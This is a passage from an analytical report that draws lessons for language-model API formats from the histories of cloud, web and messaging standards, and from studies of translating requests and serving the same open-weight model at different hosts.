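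Maffulli (2013) moved the argument to the developers' mailing list in the thread *Discussing Amazon API compatibility*. Few there opposed compatibility itself. One participant, quoted in another message in the thread, thought nobody would call it a bad thing as long as OpenStack kept its own API for features that Amazon lacked. The obstacle was finding people to do the work. Nobody had signed up to build a common internal layer that would support several APIs, and Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, had apparently abandoned its translator for Amazon's requests.

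Translation was also awkward because OpenStack gave each object a long random identifier, while EC2's interface used integers. *Discussing Amazon API compatibility* (Pipes, 2013) quotes a message in which Sean Dague complained about this mismatch. A translator had to issue an Amazon-style number for each machine and store the matching OpenStack identifier for as long as the machine existed. S3 needs much less of this because the customer chooses the file names.

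The best argument for copying EC2 was that software already existed for it. Netflix had released many of its internal tools as open source, and they worked with Amazon's cloud. In *Discussing Amazon API compatibility*, Santa Barbara (2013) preferred adding OpenStack support to the Netflix tools and asked for a sponsor, while Josh (2013) wanted usage to decide which API survived.

In Cloudscaling's *Looking in the mirror*, Bias later apologised for how he had raised the matter and denied wanting to remove OpenStack's own API. The developers eventually separated the EC2 API from OpenStack's own. Cloudscaling's *The future of OpenStack's EC2 APIs* describes a standalone bridge that translates Amazon's requests into OpenStack's public API. Its developers ran their tests against AWS first to learn the correct behaviour, then against the bridge, which is a sensible way to test a copy when no specification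 exists. In 2016 OpenStack removed the older EC2 code from Nova, and Amazon compatibility was by then an optional extra that its supporters had to maintain.

### OCCI and CIMI, the formal standards

Meanwhile, standards bodies had written interfaces that no vendor owned. The Open Grid Forum, whose members came largely from research computing, published the Open Cloud Computing Interface (OCCI) in 2011. It describes a cloud as computers, networks and storage, with links between them and actions such as "start" and "stop". The Distributed Management Task Force, an industry body, released the Cloud Infrastructure Management Interface (CIMI) in 2012, and ISO later adopted it as an international standard.

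Neither interface was widely used. OCCI's most prominent user was EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, which later moved to OpenStack's own API. Apache Deltacloud, an open-source translator, accepted CIMI requests, but the Apache Software Foundation retired the project in 2015. Amazon, Microsoft and Google never adopted either standard for their virtual machines.

The designs were reasonable, but a developer who adopted OCCI in 2012 could not use it to reach Amazon, which had most of the customers and tools. A provider that added OCCI would have gained few customers, because few programs used it. SQL's committee had started with a language that vendors were already copying, while OCCI and CIMI required the market to move away from the interfaces it was already using. Formal approval by ISO did not visibly increase adoption.

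### Kubernetes and the right to use its name

Kubernetes succeeded partly by making the differences between virtual machines matter less. A developer packs an application and the libraries it needs into a container, which runs much the same on any machine with a compatible operating system. The developer then describes the desired result in a file, for example three running copies of version 2.1 of a web shop. Kubernetes starts the copies, replaces any that fail and gradually brings in a new version when the file changes. The cloud provider still supplies the virtual machines through its own interface, but the developer rarely has to use it.

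Google released Kubernetes as open source in 2014 and gave it to the new Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, the following year. Google was well behind Amazon in the cloud market, and economic theory predicts that smaller firms will favour compatibility. Amazon sold a competing container system, but customers could install Kubernetes on Amazon's virtual machines without needing its permission, and many did. In November 2017 Amazon announced its own managed Kubernetes service. A market leader can refuse to implement a written specification much more easily than it can keep out free software that runs on the machines it rents out.

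The same month, the foundation launched a certification programme with 32 products. A vendor runs a published set of tests on its product and makes the results public. If the product passes, the vendor may call it "Certified Kubernetes" and use "Kubernetes" in its name. Vendors must renew the certification regularly with newer versions. The foundation owns the trademark, so a company that changes the core interface can lose the right to use a name that customers look for. This gives vendors a reason to conform, as a government purchasing rule did for NIST's SQL tests.

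The suite has grown to about 400 tests. They check, among other things, that Kubernetes starts containers, passes them their settings, replaces failed copies and directs traffic between them. Under the project's rules, a conformance test may not depend on an optional feature or a particular provider. That keeps the tests fair, but it also excludes much of what an application needs from a cloud:

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
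|---|---|---|---|
| Driver that attaches a disk | `ebs.csi.aws.com` | `disk.csi.azure.com` | `pd.csi.storage.gke.io` |
| Label that links a program to a cloud identity | `eks.amazonaws.com/role-arn` | `azure.workload.identity/client-id` | `iam.gke.io/gcp-service-account` |
| Example of a proprietary database | DynamoDB | Cosmos DB | Firestore |

Suppose the web shop keeps its orders in DynamoDB and its product photographs in S3. The company can start the same containers on Google's certified service within hours, but certification covers only the containers, which are probably the easiest part to move. The company also has to set up new identities and permissions, copy the photographs, and rewrite the code that handles orders, because Firestore organises and queries data differently.

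### Why customers still rarely switch clouds

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the cloud market for nearly two years and found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year (*Summary of final decision*, 2025). Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the market for basic infrastructure in 2024, and Google had 5–10%. Using several clouds is more common than switching, but even large customers that use several tend to spend most of their money with one. By 2025, S3's interface was 19 years old, and all three companies had offered Kubernetes for seven years.

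Lock-in explains the low switching rate better than customer contentment alone. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) heard directly from customers, many of whom thought that the costs of switching outweighed the benefits. It also found that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) calls the market intensely competitive and notes that Google grew faster than Microsoft or Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, but new customers and new projects can produce that growth without anyone moving an existing application.

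Fees for moving data out, called egress fees, are the most visible cost. At AWS's usual list price of about 9 cents a gigabyte, sending 10 terabytes to another provider costs around $900, or about four months' storage for the same data. The CMA could not judge the effect of such fees from what customers paid, since high fees may stop customers from moving data at all. Its *Appendix M* instead calculates the list price of a single transfer of all the data that real customers stored.

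Spread over a three-year contract, the fee came to no more than 5% of annual cloud spending for the average customer of each large provider. At that rate, a company that spends £100,000 a year would pay at most £5,000 a year for three years. The smallest customers paid a larger share than average, and a few customers of any size would have paid much more. Microsoft and AWS objected that the calculation ignored discounts and gave small customers too much weight. The CMA replied that the calculation also understated the burden on data-heavy applications, because it divided the fee by all of a customer's spending, including spending on services that hold little data.

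Fees of this size can discourage a move, but they can't by themselves explain why so few customers switch. *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) calls the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" for competition and points to how large providers bundle their products. The CMA treated the fees as one important barrier among several. It also found that differences in features and interfaces make it hard for customers to compare or substitute services, and that staff skills don't transfer well. For example, an engineer who has spent five years with Amazon's access rules and monitoring tools has to learn Microsoft's almost from scratch.

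The CMA's *Technical barriers working paper* (2024), which relied mainly on what customers and suppliers had told the regulator, provisionally concluded that Kubernetes and similar tools do not fully overcome the difficulty of switching. It singled out identity and access management, the systems that control what each person and program may do. Some customers also knowingly accepted lock-in. A company can run an open-source database in its own containers and move it anywhere, but its staff must then handle backups, upgrades and failures at night. Many companies would rather pay the cloud provider to do that.

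Providers have mixed motives for making this easier. AWS and Microsoft told the CMA that they gain customers by working well with other clouds. The CMA pointed out that they might also lose customers, or have to offer better prices to keep them. Internal documents in the CMA's *Appendix P* show that one provider, whose name the CMA withheld, considered abolishing egress fees to become the "no lock-in cloud". It decided that the plan would cost too much and that competitors could easily match it. The first provider to drop a switching cost gains little if the others follow at once, even though customers would benefit if they all dropped it.

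Pressure from regulators has since changed the fees. The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider formal investigations of AWS and Microsoft, but the CMA instead accepted voluntary steps, which it lists in *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to waive egress fees for British customers for at least 180 days when they move even a single service elsewhere. AWS's waiver previously required customers to remove everything from their accounts. The companies also promised direct links between their data centres and those of rivals. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of moving somewhat.

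By October both companies had dropped the fees and begun connecting their data centres to Google's, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026). The CMA wanted further progress on managing logins and access across clouds. In November it asked developers for evidence on this and on Kubernetes, according to *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (EconoTimes, 2026). The European Commission went further on 8 December, when it placed AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest technology platforms, and gave them six months to comply, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). None of these measures has been in force long enough to show whether more customers will switch.

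### Which of these model APIs resemble

| | S3 | EC2 | Kubernetes | Model APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core request | Store or fetch a named file | Start a machine from parts already in the cloud | Run these containers | Continue this conversation |
| Depends on objects the provider holds | Only the customer's files | Heavily | For disks and identities | Not for plain text; often for agents |
| Same request, same result elsewhere | Yes, for basic operations | Only roughly | Mostly, for the tested core | No, unless the model is the same, and then only roughly |
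| Can customers run it themselves | Yes, with compatible software | Yes, but with gaps | Yes, with the same code | Only with open-weight models |
| Who controls the design | Amazon | Amazon | A foundation | Each provider; a foundation for Open Responses |

Model APIs most resemble S3 as long as a program sends text and gets text back. Each request is small and self-contained, so a rival can accept it without reproducing the rest of the provider's service. Chat Completions also spread as S3 did, because rivals copied it. But unlike a compatible storage service, which returns the customer's own file, a compatible model endpoint returns a different model's answer.

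Agents make model APIs more like EC2's. A request that contains a `previous_response_id`, an uploaded file's identifier and a hosted search tool refers to things that exist only in one provider's account, just as the EC2 image ID `ami-0abc1234` does. A gateway that translates such a request has to keep its own record of conversations and files, which is the burden that OpenStack's developers complained about. OpenAI's and Google's newer formats resemble EC2's API more than Chat Completions does because they use stored conversations.

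Like Kubernetes, Open Responses has a foundation and public tests, and the foundation could require services to pass the tests before using the name. But Kubernetes' strongest advantage was working code that customers could install on any cloud, with or without the provider's help. Open-weight models come close, since customers can run the same model and server software, such as vLLM, on any cloud. Customers can't do this with Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, so a common format for those models requires the developer's cooperation or a gateway.

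Egress fees should matter much less for language models. A gigabyte of English text contains roughly 200 million tokens, so a company could move years of conversations for a few dollars. Lock-in through identity systems, hosted services and staff skills is a closer parallel. A company that buys its models through its existing cloud provider can use the access rules, monitoring and billing its staff already know. To buy from another seller, it would have to replace or duplicate them, even if both sellers used the same API format.

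## The web: HTML, web services and open messaging

A cloud company could copy S3 on its own by studying how Amazon's service behaved, but browser makers had to agree with one another on a format that kept growing, which took more than 20 years. As the web developed, a thorough set of standards for web services lost to a much simpler approach, and the largest company using an open standard for instant messaging abandoned it.

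### How HTML ended up with the browser makers

HTML (Hypertext Markup Language) is the format of web pages. An author puts tags in the text, such as `<b>` for bold, and a browser displays the result as a page. HTML comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which put the web's basic browser, server and code library into the public domain on 30 April 1993. CERN Courier calls this a deliberate decision to give up all rights in the software. According to CERN, there were more than 500 web servers by the end of that year.

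Anyone could now write a browser without paying or asking permission, but nothing required two browsers to behave alike. In the mid-1990s Netscape invented a `<blink>` tag for flashing text, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer had `<marquee>` for scrolling text. These did little harm, because a browser skips tags it doesn't support and still shows the text inside them. Scripts were a bigger problem because, by 1997, the two browsers gave them different ways to change a page after it had loaded. Many developers therefore wrote their scripts twice or told visitors which browser to use.

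In 2000, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, tried to clean up HTML by publishing XHTML, a version with much stricter syntax. A single syntax error could stop an XHTML page from loading properly (*When Standards Divide*, The History of the Web). The planned successor, XHTML 2, would not have been compatible with existing pages.

At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Opera and Mozilla, two smaller browser makers, proposed extending ordinary HTML instead. Their first principle, of seven reprinted by the publisher O'Reilly, was backward compatibility. They lost the vote 14 to 8, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*. Within days they set up their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). Invited members steered it, but anyone could join the mailing list and read the drafts, as its founder, Hickson, told a critic.

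W3C later adopted WHATWG's work as the basis of HTML5 and dropped XHTML 2, but the two bodies published competing versions of HTML for years. They resolved the dispute in 2019, and W3C's announcement conceded that having two official specifications was generally harmful. WHATWG now maintains the only current HTML standard, and W3C endorses snapshots of it. As with SQL, the formal body approved what vendors were already building.

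### Rules for broken pages, and shared tests

Much of WHATWG's achievement was to specify what browsers should do with mistakes. In this line, the author has closed two tags in the wrong order:

```html
<b>Sale <i>ends</b> today</i>
```

Earlier HTML standards mostly described correct pages and left browsers to guess at the rest. Browsers might show this line in much the same way but build different internal structures from it, so a script that looked for the italic text could work in one browser and fail in another. WHATWG's specification gives a procedure for such cases. On reaching `</b>`, the browser closes the italics too, then reopens them for the remaining text, as if the author had written:

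```html
<b>Sale <i>ends</i></b><i> today</i>
```

Browser makers had a strong commercial reason to want rules for handling faulty pages. The web was full of such pages that nobody would correct, and users would blame a browser that displayed them badly. Before the rules existed, a small company like Opera had to work out by experiment what Internet Explorer did with each kind of mistake. However, writing existing behaviour into the standard made it ugly. In an exchange on the website of van Kesteren (2011), a contributor to HTML lists several features he would have liked to remove, but says "the spec is written for reality".

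Web Platform Tests is a public collection of automated tests that any browser can run to check whether it follows the written standards. Since 2022, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and two software consultancies have used it in a yearly project called Interop. They pick features that developers complain about, run the relevant tests continuously and publish each browser's score.

WebKit's *Interop 2025* reports that the share of selected tests passing in every browser rose from 29% at the start of 2025 to 97% by the end of the year. Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* gives a final score of 95, probably because it counts released browsers and not experimental versions. Microsoft (2026) lists individual scores of 99% for Chrome and Firefox and 98% for Edge and Safari. The joint score is lower than any of these because a test counts only if every browser passes it, and the browsers fail different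 tests.

These figures cover only features the companies choose, and they favour those that already have good tests, so a score of 95% does not mean that 95% of the web works everywhere. The companies also choose new features each year. Four that are new to browsers or still spreading, including a faster kind of two-way connection, make up 20% of the 2026 score, according to WebKit's *Announcing Interop 2026*. Still, the rise within a single year is large, and no purchasing rule forced it, unlike with NIST's SQL tests. The vendors agreed on a list of features and made public which browsers were behind.

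### How "-webkit-" became everybody's problem

CSS (Cascading Style Sheets) is the language that sets a web page's colours, spacing and layout. For years its rules required browser makers to prefix the name of any proprietary or experimental feature, as Microsoft's *Inside the CSS Working Group* describes. Mozilla used `-moz-`, Microsoft `-ms-` and Opera `-o-`. The prefix `-webkit-` was for WebKit, the engine that ran Safari on the iPhone and, at the time, Chrome and Android's browser. Prefixes were meant to let developers try features early while knowing not to rely on them.

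Suppose a developer in 2011 wanted a menu with white text on a dark, shaded background:

```css
.menu {
  color: white;
  background: -webkit-linear-gradient(black, gray);
}
```

The menu looked fine on an iPhone. Firefox did not recognise the background, so the menu's white text was invisible on a white page. The developer could have prevented this by adding versions of the background for other browsers and a plain background colour, but many developers tested only on phones that used WebKit.

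W3C's *Minutes and Resolutions Paris F2F Monday Morning 2012-02-06* (2012) records a CSS Working Group argument in February 2012 over whether other browsers should copy WebKit's prefixed features. Mozilla's Tantek Çelik asked which `-webkit-` features Mozilla should copy, and the co-chair Peter Linss answered "Zero". Çelik replied that zero was no longer an option, and representatives of Opera and Microsoft agreed. Florian Rivoal of Opera had roughly analysed the 1,000 most popular sites and found that several percent used WebKit's prefixes with no alternative for other browsers. Opera had 15 to 20 people whose main duties included persuading sites to change, but new sites with the problem were appearing faster than the staff could contact them. Çelik complained that even advocates of web standards were teaching people to use `-webkit-`.

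Linss thought copying the prefixes would break standardisation. He compared the practice to quirks mode, in which browsers imitate the mistakes of much older ones. He had helped to build quirks mode as a temporary measure, and developers were still writing sites that depended on it. Çelik answered that developers fall into quirks mode by accident but type a prefix deliberately, and he proposed copying a prefixed feature only when a browser also supported its unprefixed name.

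The committee had contributed to the problem. Mozilla's David Baron pointed out that four major browsers had implemented 2D transforms, which rotate and stretch parts of a page, while the specification was still held up in committee. There were also gaps that only Apple could easily fill. Microsoft had copied a WebKit feature for adjusting text size on phones, then withdrawn it and asked for a proper proposal, which never came. Apple's Simon Fraser said it had probably been overlooked.

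Opera soon confirmed that it would accept some of WebKit's prefixes as its own, according to Creative Bloq's *Rethink on vendor prefixes*. Firefox did the same for all its users in 2016. WHATWG eventually wrote a standard for the `-webkit-` names that browsers need, so features invented for one engine became permanent requirements for its competitors.

In August 2012 the working group reached a rough consensus on a better policy, recorded in W3C's *Minutes and Resolutions San Diego F2F* (2012). Browsers would include experimental features only in test versions, and one way for a feature to reach general release was for three browsers to implement it. Open Responses also uses prefixes but sets no such threshold, and providers can offer extensions to paying customers immediately.

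### Why SOAP lost to plain HTTP

Web services let one program use another over the web, as model APIs do. Around 2000, Microsoft, IBM and other large vendors promoted SOAP, originally the Simple Object Access Protocol, as the common way to build them. SOAP wraps each request in an "envelope" of XML, a strict notation that uses tags like HTML's. A simpler approach, which people loosely called REST, put the request in an ordinary web address. Here is the same weather request in both, with some of SOAP's required declarations cut:

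```
SOAP:
POST /weather
<Envelope>
  <Body>
    <GetWeather><City>Paris</City></GetWeather>
  </Body>
</Envelope>

Plain HTTP:
GET /weather?city=Paris
```

The envelope could also include a header, where a program could request extra services. The WS-* family of specifications defined these services, including encryption of individual messages, guaranteed delivery, and transactions, in which several systems either all complete a change or all cancel it. Another specification, WSDL, described a service in a file from which tools could generate code. Plain HTTP had no standard equivalent for much of this.

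Tim Bray of Sun Microsystems, one of the designers of XML, became a prominent critic. In *WS Oppo* (Bray, 2004), he called the WS-* specifications "bloated, opaque, and insanely complex" and distrusted standards that committees wrote before the industry had any experience. He noted that Google, Amazon and eBay were already handling tens of millions of transactions a day without most of WS-*. For *WS Research* (Bray, 2004), he then counted 783 pages in 33 documents, including 230 on security. He retracted his earlier complaint about "thousands of pages", although one reader told him he had missed another 569.

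Amazon offered its early web services in both forms, so developers could choose. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, said that about 85% of the usage went through the simpler interface, in a remark that Lilley (2003) passed on to a W3C mailing list. Amazon's Jeff Barr, the source of the figure, confirmed it in AWS's *REST and SOAP* and on another occasion, in *REST vs. SOAP*, gave the split as 80 to 20. Noah Mendelsohn of IBM objected, according to Lilley's reply to him, that this showed only what a set of early adopters needed at the time. His objection is fair, since a small website that displays Amazon's book prices doesn't need guaranteed delivery. But other companies made similar choices. Yahoo offered only the simpler kind of interface, and Google started with only SOAP and added the alternative later, according to The Register's *Time to balance WS-\* and REST* (2008).

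SOAP's defenders had two main answers. In Microsoft's _WS-\* Specifications_, the company's Matt Powell told developers to use only the parts they needed. His colleague Mike Champion argued in Microsoft's _SOAP is Dead_ that critics were judging SOAP by consumer websites. A bank had to connect mainframes, message queues and desktop software from many vendors, and he thought WS-\* was a promising way to do it. Champion admitted he knew little first-hand about whether SOAP was thriving in such companies, and agreed the specifications needed tidying up because rival vendors had duplicated one another's work.

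Powell's advice also exposes a weakness in the design. If a bank picks one set of options and its supplier picks another, their systems can't communicate even though both follow the standards. Vendors expected tools to hide the complexity, but the tools were often incompatible. The consultant Pete Lacey satirised this in *The S stands for Simple*, a dialogue that set off a long debate among developers, as InfoQ's *S Stands for Simple* (2006) reported. In Lacey's dialogue, a developer gets SOAP working only by sticking to one vendor's software, then finds that a partner's tools can't read the description his own tools generated. His adviser says a new industry group is working to remove the ambiguities from the specifications. That group, the Web Services Interoperability Organization, really existed, and its basic rules for using the other standards account for 50 of Bray's 783 pages.

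SOAP therefore added a great deal of complexity for developers, and it often failed to deliver the compatibility that was meant to justify it. With plain HTTP, by contrast, a developer could test a request by typing an address into a browser. JSON later replaced XML in most new services, partly because programs in web pages could read it easily. SOAP survived in banks, government systems and other places that needed its extra features or had already paid for them.

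The simpler approach won because it standardised less. HTTP and JSON define how to send a request and how to write down its fields, but each company chooses the fields, which is why there are four request formats for language models.

### Google leaves open messaging

XMPP, the Extensible Messaging and Presence Protocol, makes instant messaging work like email. Someone with an account on a university's server can chat with someone on a company's server, because the two servers pass messages to each other. This is called federation. Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, in 2005 and opened it to federation early the next year. In documentation quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group, Google said users should choose a provider for its features, quality and price while still being able to talk to anyone.

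In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts, a replacement for Google Talk that did not support federation. People could still log in to their Google accounts with other XMPP programs, but contacts on outside servers stopped appearing as available, and Google did not tell its users why. Staff at an organisation with its own chat server now also needed Google accounts to reach Hangouts users.

Google defended the decision in a press statement, reported in *Google Argues It Had to Use Proprietary Tech in Hangouts*. It said that no other major company had joined the open system in seven years and that openness had exposed users to spam. It also said that XMPP defined audio and video poorly and, because it predated smartphones, took no account of their limited batteries and bandwidth. Google said it would discuss a new interface if the industry ever showed interest.

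Google also objected that Microsoft had, that same week, connected its Outlook.com email service to Google Talk without letting Google's users reach Microsoft's in return. Google's chief executive, Larry Page, complained at the company's developer conference about "people milking off one company for their own benefit", as TechRadar's *Larry Page* reports. Microsoft's customers could now talk to Google's without leaving Outlook.com, so compatibility was helping a rival more than it helped Google.

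This fits the theory that firms favour compatibility when they are small and resist it once they are large. In 2006 Google Talk was a newcomer facing AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft, and federation made its small network more useful. By 2013 Gmail had hundreds of millions of users, and Google had more to gain from keeping their conversations on its own service. But nobody outside Google knows how much this affected its decision. The technical complaints were real, and since few large rivals had joined, federation also brought Google little benefit. The strongest reply came from the EFF, which argued that new technical needs might justify a new protocol but did not require Google to keep it closed.

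The break was also less sudden than critics feared. Early tests in Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?* (2013) showed that some messages still passed between Hangouts and older XMPP programs. Nearly two years later, Google Talk was still exchanging messages with some outside servers, according to fippo's *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk* (2015). Other servers had refused Google's connections since May 2014 because Google did not encrypt them. A company can thus let an open interface decay by not maintaining it.

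### What carries over to model APIs

HTML's history suggests that a specification for model APIs should define exactly what a server does with a field it doesn't support. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible endpoint ignores some of OpenAI's fields and rejects others, and another provider may ignore or reject different ones. Browsers can usually ignore markup they don't support, because a reader can cope with a missing decoration, but a program that has requested a guaranteed data format needs an error message if the server can't provide it. In both cases, developers benefit most when every implementation handles the same fault in the same way.

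Model providers have less reason than browser makers to agree on a shared format. A browser that can't open existing pages is nearly useless, so Opera and Mozilla had to support what other companies had invented. Open-weight hosts are in a similar position, because they need customers whose programs are already written. Anthropic and Google can attract customers with their models, even if those customers have to rewrite their code. Shared tests would also cover less than they do for browsers, since they can check the fields of a response but not the quality of the answer.

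Proprietary extensions to a model API should be easier to remove than CSS's `-webkit-` prefixes were, because a company that pays for a model every month usually has someone who can update its program, while millions of web pages are unmaintained. Agent libraries could still spread one provider's extension so widely that other providers have to copy it, particularly if the committee takes as long as the CSS group took to standardize transforms.

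SOAP's failure is a reason not to standardise every hosted tool and memory service before developers know what they need, but it doesn't show that the simplest format always wins. Mendelsohn's objection also applies to Chat Completions, since many of its early users wanted only a chatbot, and agents may justify the extra structure of Responses. Coding agents also make a complex format easier to implement, because they can read long specifications and write the tedious parts, but they can't resolve an ambiguity that two vendors have interpreted differently.

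The comparison with XMPP is weaker, because model APIs lack chat's strong network effect. When Google left XMPP, people on other servers lost contact with their friends on Google's service. If a provider dropped Open Responses, its own customers would have to change their code or use a gateway, but customers of other providers would be unaffected. The more relevant risk is that a provider keeps the common endpoint running but adds new features only to its own format.

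## What controlled tests show about moving between providers

When a company changes databases or cloud providers, many things change together, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble the interface causes. A controlled test changes one thing at a time. Researchers have translated requests without changing their meaning, asked one model the same questions on different hosts, and given the same prompt to different models.

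### Translating a request into another format

Ding's translator, LLM-Rosetta, uses the hub design described earlier and passes every request through a common representation. This representation has nine types of content, such as text, images, tool calls and reasoning, and ten types of streaming event.

Ding tested the software mainly with round trips. For example, a test converts an Anthropic request into the common representation and back, then compares the result with the original field by field. The software passed all 1,364 tests, of which 987 cover the four converters (including 255 for streaming) and 377 cover supporting code.

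Round trips are the easier case, as Ding acknowledges, because the same provider's code handles both halves. If that code misread a field and then made the same mistake in reverse, the request would come back intact. A customer who changes provider needs to convert from one provider's format to another's, such as from Anthropic's to Google's. Only ten tests cover such conversions, across six pairs of formats. All ten passed, with the text, roles, tool names, tool inputs and images preserved.

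Ding wrote the unit tests alongside the software and warns that they may share its assumptions, although the sample requests came from providers' documentation and real responses. LLM-Rosetta passed the main outside check, the Open Responses conformance suite, which then had only six tests. Ding knew of no comparable independent suite for the other three formats. Trial use at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States exposed faults in how the software ordered streaming events and assembled tool calls.

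Some features can't be translated between providers' formats. Anthropic lets developers mark which part of a prompt to cache, using a field named `cache_control`, but Google's format has no equivalent field. LLM-Rosetta drops the mark, records a warning and sends the rest of the request. A developer who doesn't read the warnings might not notice the loss until they get a higher bill.

Converting between formats adds little delay. Ding timed 1,000 round-trip conversions for each of several sample requests and responses, and the medians ranged from 21 to 77 microseconds. Ding estimates that a network round trip typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds, at least 600 times as long. LiteLLM, which converts directly from one format to another, took 34 microseconds to turn a long Chat Completions conversation into Anthropic's format, while LLM-Rosetta took 76, a difference no user would notice.

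Software can already do most of what a common format would do for text, images and customer-run tools. However, there is little evidence that this holds for conversions between different providers, and none of Ding's tests examined the quality of the model's answers.

### The same model at different hosts

Several hosts can serve the same open-weight model in the same format, which makes it possible to test answer quality separately from the format. If the format and the model's name fully determined answer quality, a customer could choose a host by price alone.

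In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared hosts of six open-weight models. They sent requests through a public aggregator, a service that gives access to many hosts through one account, but tied each request to a single host and turned off automatic switching. On a small mathematics test, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B answered 40% of the questions correctly at the worst of 11 hosts and 75% at the best.

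Larger tests followed, using GSM8K (school-level word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The table gives Llama-3.3-70B's scores, with its cheapest and worst hosts.

| Test | Range across hosts | DeepInfra, $0.21 per million tokens | Cloudflare, $1.27 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 150 questions | 56–96% | 96% | 56% |
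| MMLU, 150 questions | 78–84% | 81% | 78% |
| HumanEval, 100 tasks | 63–84% | 84% | 63% |

The host that charged six times as much gave far worse answers in mathematics and programming. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, was nearly normal, so a customer who tested only general knowledge would have missed the problem.

Gaps this large were unusual. In 13 of the 17 combinations of model and test, the best and worst hosts scored within seven percentage points of each other. With 100 to 150 questions, a difference of a few points can easily arise by chance.

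Hosts' prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8, with the largest gap for the small Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers ranked each model's hosts by price and by performance, then calculated how closely the rankings matched. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means they are reversed and about 0 means they are unrelated. The median score for price and accuracy was +0.05, and it turned slightly negative when they used earlier runs. The median for price and response time was −0.61, and the score was negative in all 21 combinations, so more expensive hosts were generally faster.

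Moving from the most expensive host to the cheapest acceptable one roughly halved the typical price. The researchers counted a host as acceptable if it scored within five points of the best and answered more than 90% of requests. The cheapest acceptable host was often slower, and its slow responses took a median of 7.8 times as long as those of the fastest acceptable host.

In a 36-hour live trial, software that chose among 12 hosts of Llama-3.3-70B started with one that charged $1.04 per million tokens. It sent 130 test questions to other hosts, then moved its traffic to one that passed and charged $0.21. The test questions cost about one cent, and the total bill was 57% lower than it would have been at the original host.

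A move between hosts can thus be very cheap when the model and format stay the same and a computer can mark the answers. Much of the benefit disappears when the marking is unreliable. In a simulation where 20% of the marks were wrong, the software left 95–97% of the traffic at the original, more expensive host because it couldn't confirm that the others were good enough.

A customer has to recheck this choice regularly. The cheapest acceptable host changed in 4 of 17 comparisons within 13 days, and in 2 of 18 over the next 30 days. Prices were mostly stable. The changes happened because hosts withdrew a model, limited traffic or recovered from outages, and in one case because quality fell.

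The study used one aggregator and one location, and it doesn't explain why any host did badly. The aggregator could have caused some of the faults. In an early run, the researchers also set the output limit too low, which cut off a strong model's reasoning and made the model look severely degraded. Other testers could easily make the same mistake.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, used data from late 2025 and found that hosts' listed prices for many models cluster near the developer's own, while speed, maximum context length and error handling vary more. Their employer gains if customers believe that hosts differ, because it runs AI Ping, a service that routes requests among hosts. The clustering of prices seems hard to reconcile with the 8.8-fold range at the aggregator, but the two studies observed different sets of hosts. Li and colleagues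 also point out that an endpoint can nominally support a format and still return wrong status codes, empty error messages or fields that vary between replies.

### Chat templates, parsers and numerical precision

The server converts the JSON messages and tool descriptions in a request into a single text before passing them to the model. It does this with a chat template, a short set of formatting rules supplied with the model, which adds special markers to show where each turn begins. After the model answers, a parser on the server finds any tool calls in the text and converts them back into JSON. The request format doesn't specify how either step works, so two servers can accept identical requests and give the model different text.

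Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, published a benchmark for comparing hosts after it saw that the model's performance was inconsistent among them, as explained in Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). A developer ran the benchmark's 4,000 requests on version 0.11.0 of the vLLM server software and described the results in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*:

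| | Tool calls attempted | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM before the fixes | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

The article's text gives slightly different figures for the last row, with 971 valid calls and 316 errors, but the improvement is more than fourfold either way. vLLM returned a reply to 3,997 of the 4,000 requests both before and after the fixes, so a company that monitored only failed requests would have missed the problem.

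Most of the failures happened because the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds this marker only if the server sets an option named `add_generation_prompt`. For security, vLLM passed along only the options that the template function listed by name. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it. Without the marker, the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of producing a proper reply or tool call.

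Empty messages caused another fault. vLLM converted an empty string into a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template was written to handle strings, so it copied the list into the prompt, including its brackets.

The parser was also too strict. Kimi's tool calls should have labels such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`. The parser tried to split the label at the dot, found none and discarded an otherwise valid call. According to the Kimi team, the model tends to imitate labels already in the conversation. A customer who brings a conversation history from another provider can therefore trigger the fault even if the JSON is valid. Moonshot's own API prevents this by renaming the old labels before passing the history to the model.

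Moonshot corrected the template, and the developer proposed changes to vLLM. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not include, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API blocks these calls by restricting which tokens the model can generate, and vLLM had no equivalent check at the time. Later versions may do better.

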